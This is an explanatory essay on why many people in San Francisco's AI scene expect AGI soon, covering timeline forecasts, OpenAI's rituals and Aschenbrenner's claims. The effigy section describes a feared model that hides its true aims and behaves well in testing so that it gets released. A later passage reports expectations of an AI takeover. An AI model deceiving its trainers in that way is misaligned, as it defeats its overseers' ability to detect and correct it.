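# "Feel the AGI": how San Francisco's AI scene sustains the belief that AGI is near

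## The San Francisco AI scene and what "short timelines" means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions vary and there is no settled test for it, but many of the people who build AI in and around San Francisco expect it within a few years, as do many of the investors, safety researchers and writers around them. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has called this expectation the "San Francisco consensus". It influences the slogans people chant at work, the parties they go to, the podcasts they listen to and, for some, whether they save for retirement.

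Explaining why so many people in San Francisco think AGI is near doesn't settle whether they are right. A community can reward a belief that is also true, so the belief's local popularity doesn't show that it is a fad.

### AGI, timelines and medians

A "timeline" is a person's forecast of when AGI, or some other stated level of AI, will arrive. People have "short timelines" if they expect AGI within about five years of making the forecast. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, points out that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all had short timelines by April 2025. These companies are three of the "frontier labs", which train the most capable models.

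A forecast of when AGI will arrive means little unless it specifies what counts as AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models under human direction, defines AGI as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. It also shows how much the date depends on the event being forecast. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter post on that autumn's forecasts, lists other events people may mean when they give a date, including the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

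The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit in Berkeley that produced *AI 2027*, tries to get round the problem with narrower milestones. An "Automated Coder", in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), is an AI so useful that an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's November forecast, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, turns on two further milestones:

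- A "Superhuman AI Researcher" exists roughly when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than have the best human team in the world with no AI.
- "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

Top-Expert-Dominating AI is a higher standard than AGI, which only has to match people at most intellectual work. A Superhuman AI Researcher could be narrower, since a system might take over AI research and still be bad at legal work. Forecasters care so much about this milestone because it could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help and each generation speeds up the next. If that works, superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks) could come soon after an automated researcher.

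Even when the target is fixed, a single date leaves out a lot. Forecasters usually give a median, the date by which they think there is a 50% chance that the AI will have arrived. In spring 2026 Sentinel, a forecasting group that monitors global risks, published a median of 2031 for an AI system much better than the best human at every cognitive task, assuming no catastrophe and no deliberate slowdown. When a reader asked how the group got that number, it gave the five forecasters' individual medians: 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050. The middle one is 2031, but the average is almost 2036. Three of the five forecasters had short timelines.

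Each of those five medians also summarizes a range of possible dates. One forecaster gave a 10% chance of superintelligence by October 2027. Another's 90th percentile was "never", meaning at least a 10% chance that it would never arrive. Repeating "Sentinel says 2031" leaves all of this out. Someone with a median of 2031 can reasonably prepare for superintelligence in 2028, and their forecast could still have been reasonable if 2031 passes without it.

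The title of *AI 2027* caused a similar confusion. In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published, but their medians were somewhat later. A median can fall after the most likely year because the probability trails off over many later years. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and no other year more than 10%, 2027 is the most likely year, but the forecaster still thinks AGI will probably not arrive that year.

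Some believers decline to give a date. One is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has warned about superhuman AI since the 2000s. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) says its staff would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

Clearing up the definitions doesn't end the disagreement either. Sarma and colleagues observe that even colleagues who share an employer, a similar education and the same evidence often disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. If so, forecasts may also depend on things other than the data, such as a person's prior assumptions, temperament or social circle.

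### Who makes up the scene

"San Francisco" in this debate usually includes Berkeley, across the bay, and the peninsula, the suburbs to the south where Google, Meta and many venture capital firms have offices. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in the city itself. Google DeepMind is based in London, but many of its researchers work on the peninsula.

By late 2026 the AI industry was hard to miss in San Francisco. *Robot cage fights and snorting nanoparticles* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes driverless cars weaving around cyclists, billboards urging employers to "stop hiring humans" and an old mattress showroom where humanoid robots fight each other in front of fans. *‘Nobody ate, nobody drank’* (The Irish Times, 2026) also describes soaring wealth, rising rents and widening social divides.

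The younger founders and investors came in with the boom that followed ChatGPT. *AI Techies!*, an early post about them on the economics blog Noahpinion, describes youngish people who often live in group houses in a few neighborhoods near the center of the city, an area one investor named "Cerebral Valley". The wider subculture it describes also includes founders from other parts of the tech industry, junior venture capitalists, and some amateur artists and philosophers. The post estimates the whole subculture at "perhaps a few thousand people", even on the most generous definition. That is one blogger's guess from the start of the boom, and the labs have hired heavily since, but a scene of roughly that size helps explain why the same names keep recurring.

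Berkeley's AI crowd includes two overlapping movements, the rationalists and the effective altruists, that were discussing AGI and its dangers long before there was any money in it. The rationalist movement grew up around blogs, above all LessWrong, about how to reason well under uncertainty. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them have concluded that preventing an AI disaster is one of the top priorities. People from the rationalist movement run Lighthaven, a Berkeley conference venue that hosts many of the scene's gatherings.

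Daniel Kokotajlo's career is the clearest example of how closely these circles connect. In 2021 he published a blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year guess at the future of AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the post could pass for a somewhat garbled history of the years that followed, and OpenAI hired him about a year after it appeared. He broke with the company in 2024, in a dispute that The New York Times covered, and founded the AI Futures Project. Scott Alexander, the rationalist blogger who writes Astral Codex Ten, was one of his co-authors on *AI 2027*. The praise for Kokotajlo's track record therefore comes from a collaborator, though anyone can check it against the original post.

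Other groups are linked in similar ways. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, began as a team within a research group that Paul Christiano founded after he too left OpenAI. Writers also mix with founders. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a 2026 gathering of forecasters where a startup founder told Alexander, who believed him, that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months.

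When five people in the scene agree, they may not have reached their views independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five strangers would be. This doesn't make anyone's forecast wrong.

### Where forecasts stood in late 2026

The autumn of 2026 shows how quickly new evidence can travel through such a network. In April, the AI Futures Project had reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly. On November 5, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, in which it examined internal data and interviewed staff.

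*前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网, describes how METR tracked an internal index that combines the scores of Anthropic's models on many tests. The index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. METR estimated the speed-up at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also offered a "guess" that by October 2026 around 80% of the extra speed came from AI itself. It judged that growth in computing power could not explain the change, but the public version of the report omits the evidence for this.

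Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI progress at Anthropic was about 1.7 times its historical rate (four fifths of an extra 0.9 is roughly 0.7). Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, so they revised their forecasts sharply. On November 10 they all said that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows development. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. He responded to the new forecast on X with fear, sadness and anger, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people hold short timelines because they find them pleasant.

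The group extrapolated several trends and got dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher ranging from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. The February date came from the group's existing model, using only the runs that matched the METR estimate. The 2028 date came from extending engineers' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work, which the group concedes may be too optimistic. The group also warned that it had published in a hurry and might have made modeling errors. The largest single input, in my view, was still METR's study of one company, and the share of the speed-up that METR credited to AI was a guess.

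Forecasts of this kind soon reached readers outside the scene. On November 19, in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) told readers of Defense One, a military news site, that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

Not every believer went as far. Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and worried that some people now treated full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also thought that much of the shift toward shorter timelines came late, because the labs had been describing their own acceleration for months and people should have believed them sooner. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, by Mowshowitz's account, now expected superintelligence by 2030, while Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within six to 12 months. These are all short timelines, but they would justify quite different plans.

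The forecasts also came amid real achievements. In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checkable version of the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Anyone who had expected AI to stall well short of this was wrong, though proving theorems is only one kind of intellectual work.

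Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. He found that superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had done better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, since what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18. Todd is not a neutral judge, having argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he counts his own forecasts among those that were too slow. His comparison supports the scene's view of how fast AI has recently progressed, but it can't show that AGI is near.

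### Four possible explanations

Noahpinion lists several beliefs the scene shares, including that AI will replace most jobs, and adds that any of them may be largely true or largely false. Either way, they motivate people and give them a sense of purpose. Four explanations are possible for why so many people around San Francisco share short timelines, and more than one may be right.

People in the scene may have better evidence, since lab staff use unreleased models and see internal data months before anyone else. Sean Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggested to Fortune (2025) that someone very optimistic about present techniques is more likely to join a company that is betting on them. Friends and colleagues may also change one another's minds or make doubt uncomfortable to voice. And many people in the scene have a financial incentive, because they own shares, run companies or manage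 funds that gain value when others expect AGI soon. That incentive became harder to ignore on November 19, 2026, the date *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives for Anthropic's stock market debut.

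## The "Feel the AGI" chant and other rituals at OpenAI

The scene's best-known slogan, "Feel the AGI", comes from Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024. He arrived with a strong reputation, having built AlexNet with his doctoral adviser Geoffrey Hinton and a third researcher. Many date the modern AI boom from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, has said he "stalked" Sutskever to recruit him, and Fortune (2025) notes that many others were then hesitant to pursue AGI.

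Most of the public record of OpenAI's rituals comes from one journalist, Karen Hao, who wrote about the company for The Atlantic and then in her book *Empire of AI* (2025). Hao interviewed about 90 current and former OpenAI employees, but most of the people who described Sutskever's behavior to her spoke anonymously.

### The speeches and the chant

One story comes from court testimony and doesn't depend on Hao. Elon Musk, another co-founder, sued Altman, OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying the company's nonprofit mission. The trial began in a federal court in Oakland in April 2026, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, who had joined as an intern in 2017, testified that Sutskever used to get up on tables and give impassioned speeches, typically about the approaching science-fiction-like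 future, according to Lopatto and Field's live coverage for The Verge (2026). OpenAI then had about 50 people, most of them doctoral students or recent graduates, and Achiam compared it to a university lab.

Achiam gave this account in court, under his own name. He still works at OpenAI, owns millions of dollars of its shares and has sold more than $10 million worth, so he isn't a neutral witness, but he has no obvious reason to make up the tables. He also remembered Sutskever describing football fields of silicon chips making enormous calculations. That is a fair description of a large AI data center today, so Sutskever predicted at least this much correctly.

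The chant came roughly five years later. In November 2023, just after OpenAI's board had fired Altman, Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic that "feel the AGI" was Sutskever's constant refrain and that he had led employees in chanting it at the 2022 holiday party. They named no witness to the chant. Staff liked the phrase enough to make a "Feel the AGI" emoji for reacting to Slack messages. ChatGPT had come out at the end of November 2022, so people at the party had a good reason to be excited apart from Sutskever's influence.

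Later accounts change where the chants took place. MIT Technology Review's *Are you feeling it?*, an essay in a series on conspiracy theories, describes Sutskever leading them at "team meetings", though it presents this as hearsay. The party setting is more reliable because it comes from the original report. The difference matters because an employee can skip a chant at a party more easily than one at a meeting, which is closer to part of the job.

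The phrase doesn't include a date, so someone with a median forecast of 2027 and someone with a median of 2040 could both have chanted it sincerely. In a 2023 interview with Patel, Sutskever hesitated to say how long AGI would take, partly because "optimistic people who are working on the technology" tend to underestimate the time. But *Who is Ilya Sutskever* (Mollman, 2023) reports his view that superintelligence could come within ten years, and Hinton, one of the few people Hao names, told her that by the summer of 2023 Sutskever thought AGI was imminent.

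### The effigy

Hao and Warzel's 2023 article also included the story of the effigy. According to Business Insider's summary, two people familiar with the event said Sutskever commissioned a wooden figure from a local artist to represent an "unaligned" AI, then set it on fire at a leadership retreat earlier that year. In *Empire of AI*, Hao dates the burning to 2022. Both dates may be right, since some accounts of the book mention burnings at two retreats, but the witnesses are anonymous in either case.

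According to the book, the effigy represented an AGI that OpenAI had built and believed to be "aligned", meaning that it pursued the aims its makers intended, but had then found to be lying. Sutskever told his colleagues that OpenAI's duty in that case would be to destroy it.

This fear is more specific than the fear of an openly hostile AI. A company trains a model partly by rewarding answers that its testers approve of. A model that shares the company's aims will earn those rewards, but so might one with quite different aims, if it has worked out that good behavior is the way to get released. The two would look the same in testing, and the company might learn which one it had only after the model had become powerful and very valuable. The people in charge would then have every reason to explain away evidence that the model's aims differed from theirs, and burning the figure was a promise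 not to do so.

Retellings often leave this out and present the fire, like the chant, as a sign of a cult. Intelligibberish (2026), a blog post about a podcast interview that Hao gave in March 2026, keeps the words "deceptive AGI" but treats the ceremony mainly as proof that a scientific institution was turning into something like a religion. That may be true, but the ceremony's message was that OpenAI's greatest success might turn out to be a disaster, which suggests that its aim was not only to build enthusiasm.

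The promise was also easy to make. Destroying a wooden figure costs very little, while scrapping a model would waste the large sum spent training it. The closest thing to a test of the promise in the trial coverage is testimony from Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee. Lopatto and Field report that he told the court the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model release. A delay is also a sacrifice for the company, though a far smaller one than destroying a model.

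### The bunker

At a meeting with new researchers in the summer of 2023, Sutskever began a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker". One of them interrupted to ask what bunker he meant. "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," he replied, adding that going inside would be optional. The account comes from Hao's book excerpt in The Atlantic, which Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes at length.

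Hetzner and Ivanova (2025) retold the story for Fortune in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, and neither OpenAI nor Sutskever responded to their request for comment. The word "doomsday" is misleading because, according to Hao, Sutskever was worried that governments around the world would want a technology as powerful as AGI so badly that the scientists who made it would need protection, much as someone might have worried about the physicists who built the first atomic bomb.

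The only source for the exchange is an unnamed researcher who was in the room. Two other unnamed sources told Hao that Sutskever "commonly mentioned" such a bunker, which supports the claim that he talked about it often but doesn't confirm this conversation. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI's Top Scientist Wanted to "Build a Bunker Before We Release AGI"*, presents these two as witnesses to the exchange and says Sutskever spoke "matter-of-factly", but Hao wrote only that he "replied". His tone is therefore unknown, and the line about the bunker being optional could be a joke. He brought up the bunker often, which makes a throwaway joke less likely, but it could have been a running joke.

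The same researcher gave Hao the most quoted line, that Sutskever belonged to a group who believed that "building AGI will bring about a rapture". The researcher insisted that this was literal. It is weak evidence of what Sutskever himself believed, because it is one person's description of other people's beliefs, and that person was clearly surprised by the bunker.

### How the slogan spread

The phrase spread from OpenAI's office to X, where Altman used it in February 2025 to promote a new model, GPT-4.5. He wrote that trying the model had been more of a "feel the AGI" moment for discerning testers than he had expected. He meant the surprise a person feels when a model does something they didn't think it could do, a slight change from the holiday party, where the phrase referred to a goal the company was approaching.

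A month later Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, brought the phrase to general readers. In his column, which the Oman Observer republished as *AI will soon be smarter than humans*, he wrote that people in San Francisco "talk about 'feeling the AGI'" and that the idea of AGI there "isn't fringe or exotic". The Times headline was "Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready", but the web address includes the words "why I'm feeling the AGI", as reproduced in the AI Now Institute's critique of what it calls the AGI mythology.

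Roose gave readers evidence for his feeling that AGI was near. He pointed out that GPT-4o had scored 9% on a hard mathematics competition and that o1, which OpenAI released several months later, had scored 74%. He also cited a partner at the startup accelerator Y Combinator, who said that a quarter of its current startups were using AI to write nearly all their code. He conceded that AI executives profit from hype, and that a shortage of energy or chips, or the limits of current methods, could delay AGI by years. But he argued that the time to prepare was now, even if AGI didn't arrive until 2036.

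The other half of Roose's case was testimony from engineers and entrepreneurs, who told him every week that huge change was close. For confirmation, he turned to people outside the companies, including Hinton, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Ben Buchanan, who had been President Biden's AI adviser. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR, 2025) compared the column with one that Ezra Klein had published in the Times shortly before, in which Klein described "person after person" from the labs and government telling him that AGI was about to happen. Klein's piece was a conversation with Buchanan, and Roose quoted Klein praising one of OpenAI's research tools. The two journalists therefore shared some of their evidence, though a reader of both columns might have thought they had reached the same conclusion independently.

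Roose also predicted, rather accurately so far, that one or more companies would claim to have built AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027, and that people would then argue about the definition. On September 3, 2026, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Brockman told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When someone asked whether this was a formal declaration, he answered that AGI no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

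Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term. The change is convenient, because nobody can check whether it is reasonable to feel that an era has begun. According to press reports cited by the AI Now Institute, the agreement with Microsoft had defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. That is a strange definition of intelligence, but an accountant could check it.

Critics use the phrase too. Al-Sibai put "Feel The AGI" above her account of the bunker, and the title of the MIT Technology Review essay plays on it. So the slogan's fame is weak evidence of how many people believe what it implies.

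### What a chant can do

Inside a company, though, a slogan that people shout together may do more than advertise a belief. Michael Chwe, a political scientist, argued in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that public ceremonies are useful because they create common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Applied to the holiday party, the argument runs like this:

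1. Before the chant, many employees privately suspect that AGI is close. Saying so sounds grandiose, so they keep quiet, and each takes the others' silence for doubt.
2. During the chant, each employee hears the others say it. Each learns that the idea is acceptable here.
3. Each employee also sees that everyone else is hearing the same thing. So each knows that the others now know it too.
4. The next morning, anyone can treat AGI's arrival as a premise in a meeting without having to defend it. Anyone who objects knows that they are objecting in front of people who have all heard each other agree.

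The third step distinguishes a chant from a memo. If Sutskever had emailed every employee separately to say that most of their colleagues felt the AGI, each would have known this but could not have been sure that the others knew it too. They might therefore all have stayed quiet.

A passing remark can have the same effect as a chant. When Sutskever mentioned "the bunker" to a room of new researchers as though everyone had already heard of it, he treated AGI's arrival as settled, and the newcomers could see one another learning that people talked this way at OpenAI. One of them did interrupt, so the effect could be resisted.

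The chant makes it common knowledge that everyone said the words, but not that everyone believes them. People also join in at parties because they have been drinking or because the chief scientist is watching. Suppose that 95% of believers and 80% of doubters would chant. An employee who had thought a particular colleague was equally likely to be a believer or a doubter should, after hearing that colleague chant, raise the estimate of belief only to about 54% (0.95 divided by the sum of 0.95 and 0.80). These figures are made up, but when nearly everyone would join in regardless of belief, joining in is very weak evidence of belief. An employee who forgets this will overestimate how many colleagues agree, and doubters may each conclude that they are alone.

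Sutskever's public statements about OpenAI did not always match his private views, so employees could not rely on them to judge his confidence in the company. By mid-2023, according to Hao's sources, he was losing faith in OpenAI's ability to keep up the technical progress it needed to reach AGI, and in Altman's fitness to lead it there. Yet when he left in May 2024, he said publicly that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". He still seems to believe in AGI, although he has since become more doubtful that scaling up existing methods will be enough.

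### Or just a start-up with a slogan

This may be reading too much into a party, since start-ups with a mission commonly have slogans, odd traditions and in-jokes. OpenAI in its early years was also a small group of young people who spent most of their time together. Brockman held his 2019 wedding at the office, and Sutskever officiated. Hao told Big Think that many Silicon Valley companies cultivate a sense of mission, though she thinks OpenAI "definitely took it to a different level".

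OpenAI's best-documented in-joke is a trophy shaped like the back half of a donkey. Achiam testified that in February 2018 Musk told a meeting of 50 or 60 people that he was leaving, and worried aloud about what would happen if DeepMind reached AGI first. Achiam, then a safety researcher, thought Musk was proposing a reckless race and challenged him. By Achiam's account, Musk called him a jackass. Musk denied in his testimony that he had called anyone that. At the next meeting Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, gave Achiam the trophy, inscribed with the instruction never to stop being a jackass for safety.

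The trophy was obviously a joke, but because it was given in front of everyone, the whole room could see that colleagues would back a junior employee who stood up to a founder. So a funny ritual can still create common knowledge, including the knowledge that dissent is welcome. The argument in this story, however, was about how to reach AGI safely, and nobody involved doubted that AGI would come.

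People at OpenAI could be sincere even when they joked. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who spent two years there, wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that the people he met were "dead serious about the mission", though he admitted that he mostly dealt with those who cared about safety. Hao, a much harsher critic, at first thought the talk of utopia and extinction was rhetoric, but she changed her mind after meeting people whose voices trembled as they described it.

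The two readings differ on whether the rituals changed anyone's forecast, or what anyone was willing to say. If they did, new employees should come to expect AGI sooner after they join, and their forecasts should shift more than those of people who see the same models in a workplace without such rituals. Doubters should also be franker in an anonymous survey than in a meeting, and should underestimate how many colleagues share their doubts. If "Feel the AGI" was only a slogan, none of this should happen, and people who found it silly should have been able to say so without consequences.

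The available evidence is much rougher. Hao says that the beliefs of some OpenAI employees she has followed for years have "dramatically shifted" since they joined, and she blames echo chambers. Social influence could explain the shift, but over the same years those employees watched the company's models go from writing shaky paragraphs to passing professional exams, which should also have changed their minds. Sutskever also reportedly asked job candidates whether they felt the AGI. If their answers affected who got hired, some of the agreement at the holiday party came from hiring people who already believed, and the chant merely revealed it. Employees may also have felt pressure from their leaders to agree, as some lab researchers report that theirs encourage talk of self-improving AI.

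Staff departures are a poor test of whether OpenAI researchers still expect AGI. When Meta hired some of them away in 2025, Gizmodo took it as a sign that Mark Zuckerberg was right to bet that "every missionary has a price". Their leaving may show how loyal they were to OpenAI, but Meta was hiring them to build AGI, so it doesn't show whether they had stopped expecting it.

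## The claim that only a few hundred people see what is coming

OpenAI's employees chanted "Feel the AGI" among themselves. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee, expressed the same conviction publicly in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a 165-page essay dedicated to Sutskever. He wrote that "perhaps a few hundred people" understood what was about to happen, that most of them were in San Francisco and the AI labs, and that he had found himself among them.

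Aschenbrenner had worked under Sutskever on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to align AI much smarter than its supervisors. He says OpenAI dismissed him that spring after he sent the board a memo about security, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a long review of his forecasts. He took his title from a phrase AI researchers already used. "Situational awareness" usually means a model's awareness of its own circumstances, which worries safety researchers (Fortune, 2025). Aschenbrenner applied the phrase to people, and he wanted governments and investors to acquire this awareness.

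### Aschenbrenner's case

He gave reasons to trust the few hundred. They had foreseen the recent advances in AI when others called them crazy, because they "trusted the trendlines". He also said they were the smartest people he had ever met and were building the technology. But he wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether they would be right again, and that they might end up as an odd footnote in history.

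Some evidence suggests that experts had been too cautious. In August 2021, professional forecasters predicted how well AI would do by June 2022 on MATH, a set of hard problems from high-school competitions. The best models' scores rose from about 5% to 50%, well above the top of the forecasters' range, and the typical machine-learning researcher had been even more pessimistic. But Aschenbrenner picked out his few hundred people after seeing the results. Any large crowd will include some people who were right about the last few years and can be identified in hindsight. Without a list of members made before the results, nobody can check how often the group was wrong.

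The forecast comes from a calculation he calls "counting the OOMs" (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten). The computing power used to train leading models had grown roughly threefold a year, or about half an order of magnitude. Better algorithms had contributed about as much again by getting the same performance from less computing. Together, these multiply "effective compute" by roughly ten each year.

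Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. He expected another 3 to 6 orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, plus gains from "unhobbling" models, for example by letting them use tools and think for longer before answering. He argued that a second jump of the same size could produce AGI, by which he meant a system that could do all the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

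The weak step is the assumption that equal increases in effective compute bring equal jumps in general ability. Aschenbrenner had many test scores to support it, but nobody can measure the gap in general ability between a high-schooler and a researcher.

Readers can do this calculation without knowing anyone at a lab. Aschenbrenner himself wrote that situational awareness "isn't actually that hard" once you look at the trends, which is difficult to reconcile with his claim that only a few hundred people had it. His argument relied more on insiders when he discussed the "data wall", the worry that labs would run out of internet text to train on. He quoted Dario Amodei's guess that this would not stop progress, but noted that the labs were keeping their research on the problem secret, so readers largely had to take the insiders' word. He added to this "insider bullishness" an intuitive argument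 that models could learn more from each text, as a student does by working slowly through a textbook. He also admitted "a very real chance things stall out".

### Schmidt's consensus and its dates

Eric Schmidt describes a similar belief, the "San Francisco consensus," with more distance. In his December 2025 essay *The San Francisco Consensus*, he argues that most of the people leading AI development agree on three premises despite their public quarrels: larger models will keep bringing rapid progress, superintelligence may be two to five years away, and advanced AI will bring humanity unprecedented benefits. The last premise is far from universal in the scene. MIRI, for example, takes short timelines seriously but fears a catastrophe.

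Schmidt was using the label by April 2025, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025), and he has attached several dates to it. Sadki's *Eric Schmidt's San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence* quotes a speech Schmidt gave in Paris in July 2025, and The Singju Post (2026) has a transcript of a talk from March 2026. The last column of the table below counts forward from the date of each statement.

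| Occasion | What he said was coming | How soon | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early talk, 2025 | AGI, as smart as the best person in each field | 3–5 years | 2028–2030 |
| Paris, July 2025 | "the entire world will change" | 2–6 years, 3 on average | 2027–2031 |
| Harvard, December 2025 | AI that learns on its own | 4 years | Late 2029 |
| Essay, December 2025 | Superintelligence | 2–5 years | Late 2027–2030 |
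| Talk, March 2026 | Superintelligence, through self-improvement | 2–3 years | 2028–2029 |

The implied dates all fall between 2027 and 2031, so the consensus date has not kept moving later. But the predicted event has changed from one occasion to the next, and someone could reasonably expect AGI by 2029 without expecting superintelligence by then.

Schmidt has been more cautious than the people he describes. RAISE Summit's page for the Paris speech, *AI and the Genesis of a New Epoch*, gives his estimate as about six years, compared with the builders' three. In the speech he said that people agree, but "it's not necessarily true that the consensus is true". In his essay he recalls that many in Silicon Valley were too optimistic about the internet in the 2000s. He also notes that many Europeans are more skeptical about the pace of AI and that China has concentrated on practical uses. But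 he has a stake in AI, since he told his audience in March 2026 that he had started a data center company.

In an early version of the talk, Schmidt joked that he called it the San Francisco consensus because everyone who believes it is in San Francisco, and he wondered whether it was something in the water. By March 2026 he had turned this around, saying that "everyone in San Francisco believes this — everyone I know, anyway".

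Neither version is literally true. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in London, predicting a system with all human cognitive abilities in three to five years. The people Schmidt knows in San Francisco are not a random sample of the city. He acknowledges this with the word "anyway", but someone whose friends all work in AI can easily forget that qualification.

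Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment who writes about the politics of AI, says in *A Coalition For The Future* that it is hard to arrive in the Bay Area without feeling that you have been missing something profound. He says people there suggest to newcomers, in many ways, that "only here, you get to partake in some hidden conversation" about how AI and the world will unfold. He felt this most strongly at The Curve, a Berkeley conference he had just attended.

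Leicht was affectionately describing a feeling, so his description isn't evidence that the hidden conversation contains any secrets. But the feeling gives people who find the conversation convincing a reason to move to the city. It also makes it easier for people to discount an objection from Brussels or Bangalore before they've heard it out.

### What insiders know

Lab staff do know things that outsiders don't. They use unreleased models, see which training runs failed, and know what their company plans to build next. The AI Futures Project's sharp revision after METR's report on Anthropic suggests that even well-connected outsiders had been missing an important fact, much as Aschenbrenner's claim would predict.

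Inside knowledge may have helped Aschenbrenner too. He predicted that models would improve greatly if they could spend much longer working on a problem, and a few months later OpenAI released o1, which does this. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* credits him with foresight because the labs had not yet settled on the idea, but he had recently worked at OpenAI.

This kind of advantage doesn't last long. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a model with reasoning abilities comparable to o1's. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, DeepSeek relied on published research and reverse engineering, and spent a fraction of what the leading American labs did. Aschenbrenner had expected open-source developers to find it much harder to compete once the labs stopped publishing their methods.

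An advantage of a few months helps a lot in predicting the next model but much less in predicting the end of the decade. Suppose a lab researcher in June 2024 could see six months ahead. To forecast whether AGI would arrive by the end of 2027, the researcher would still have had to guess at the other three years, using much the same trend lines as everyone else.

Well-informed people also disagree with one another. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and another AI researcher, Ege Erdil, discussed the chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and Erdil at around 20%. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040.

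Erdil has looked at the trends. Aschenbrenner used a 2022 paper that Erdil co-wrote as a source of good data on how quickly algorithms improve. The two guests agreed that either probability was high enough to require a serious plan, so the difference between their dates matters less for policy than it might seem.

### An answer to every objection

Aschenbrenner's claim is flawed because it can be used to explain away any disagreement. He accused mainstream pundits of "willful blindness" and also dismissed people in San Francisco who had thought about AGI for years. He wrote that the "doomers" had become ossified and that the accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, were dilettantes. He said the smartest people had converged on his own position, which he called "AGI realism".

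By this point, a person counts as aware largely because they agree with him. If so, aware people agree with him by definition, and their agreement isn't evidence that he is right.

Most outsiders would disagree with Aschenbrenner if AGI were decades away, just as they would if it were three years away and they hadn't noticed. A believer who attributes all disagreement to ignorance can't tell these two situations apart, and has no reason to check whether any of the outsiders have found a real obstacle.

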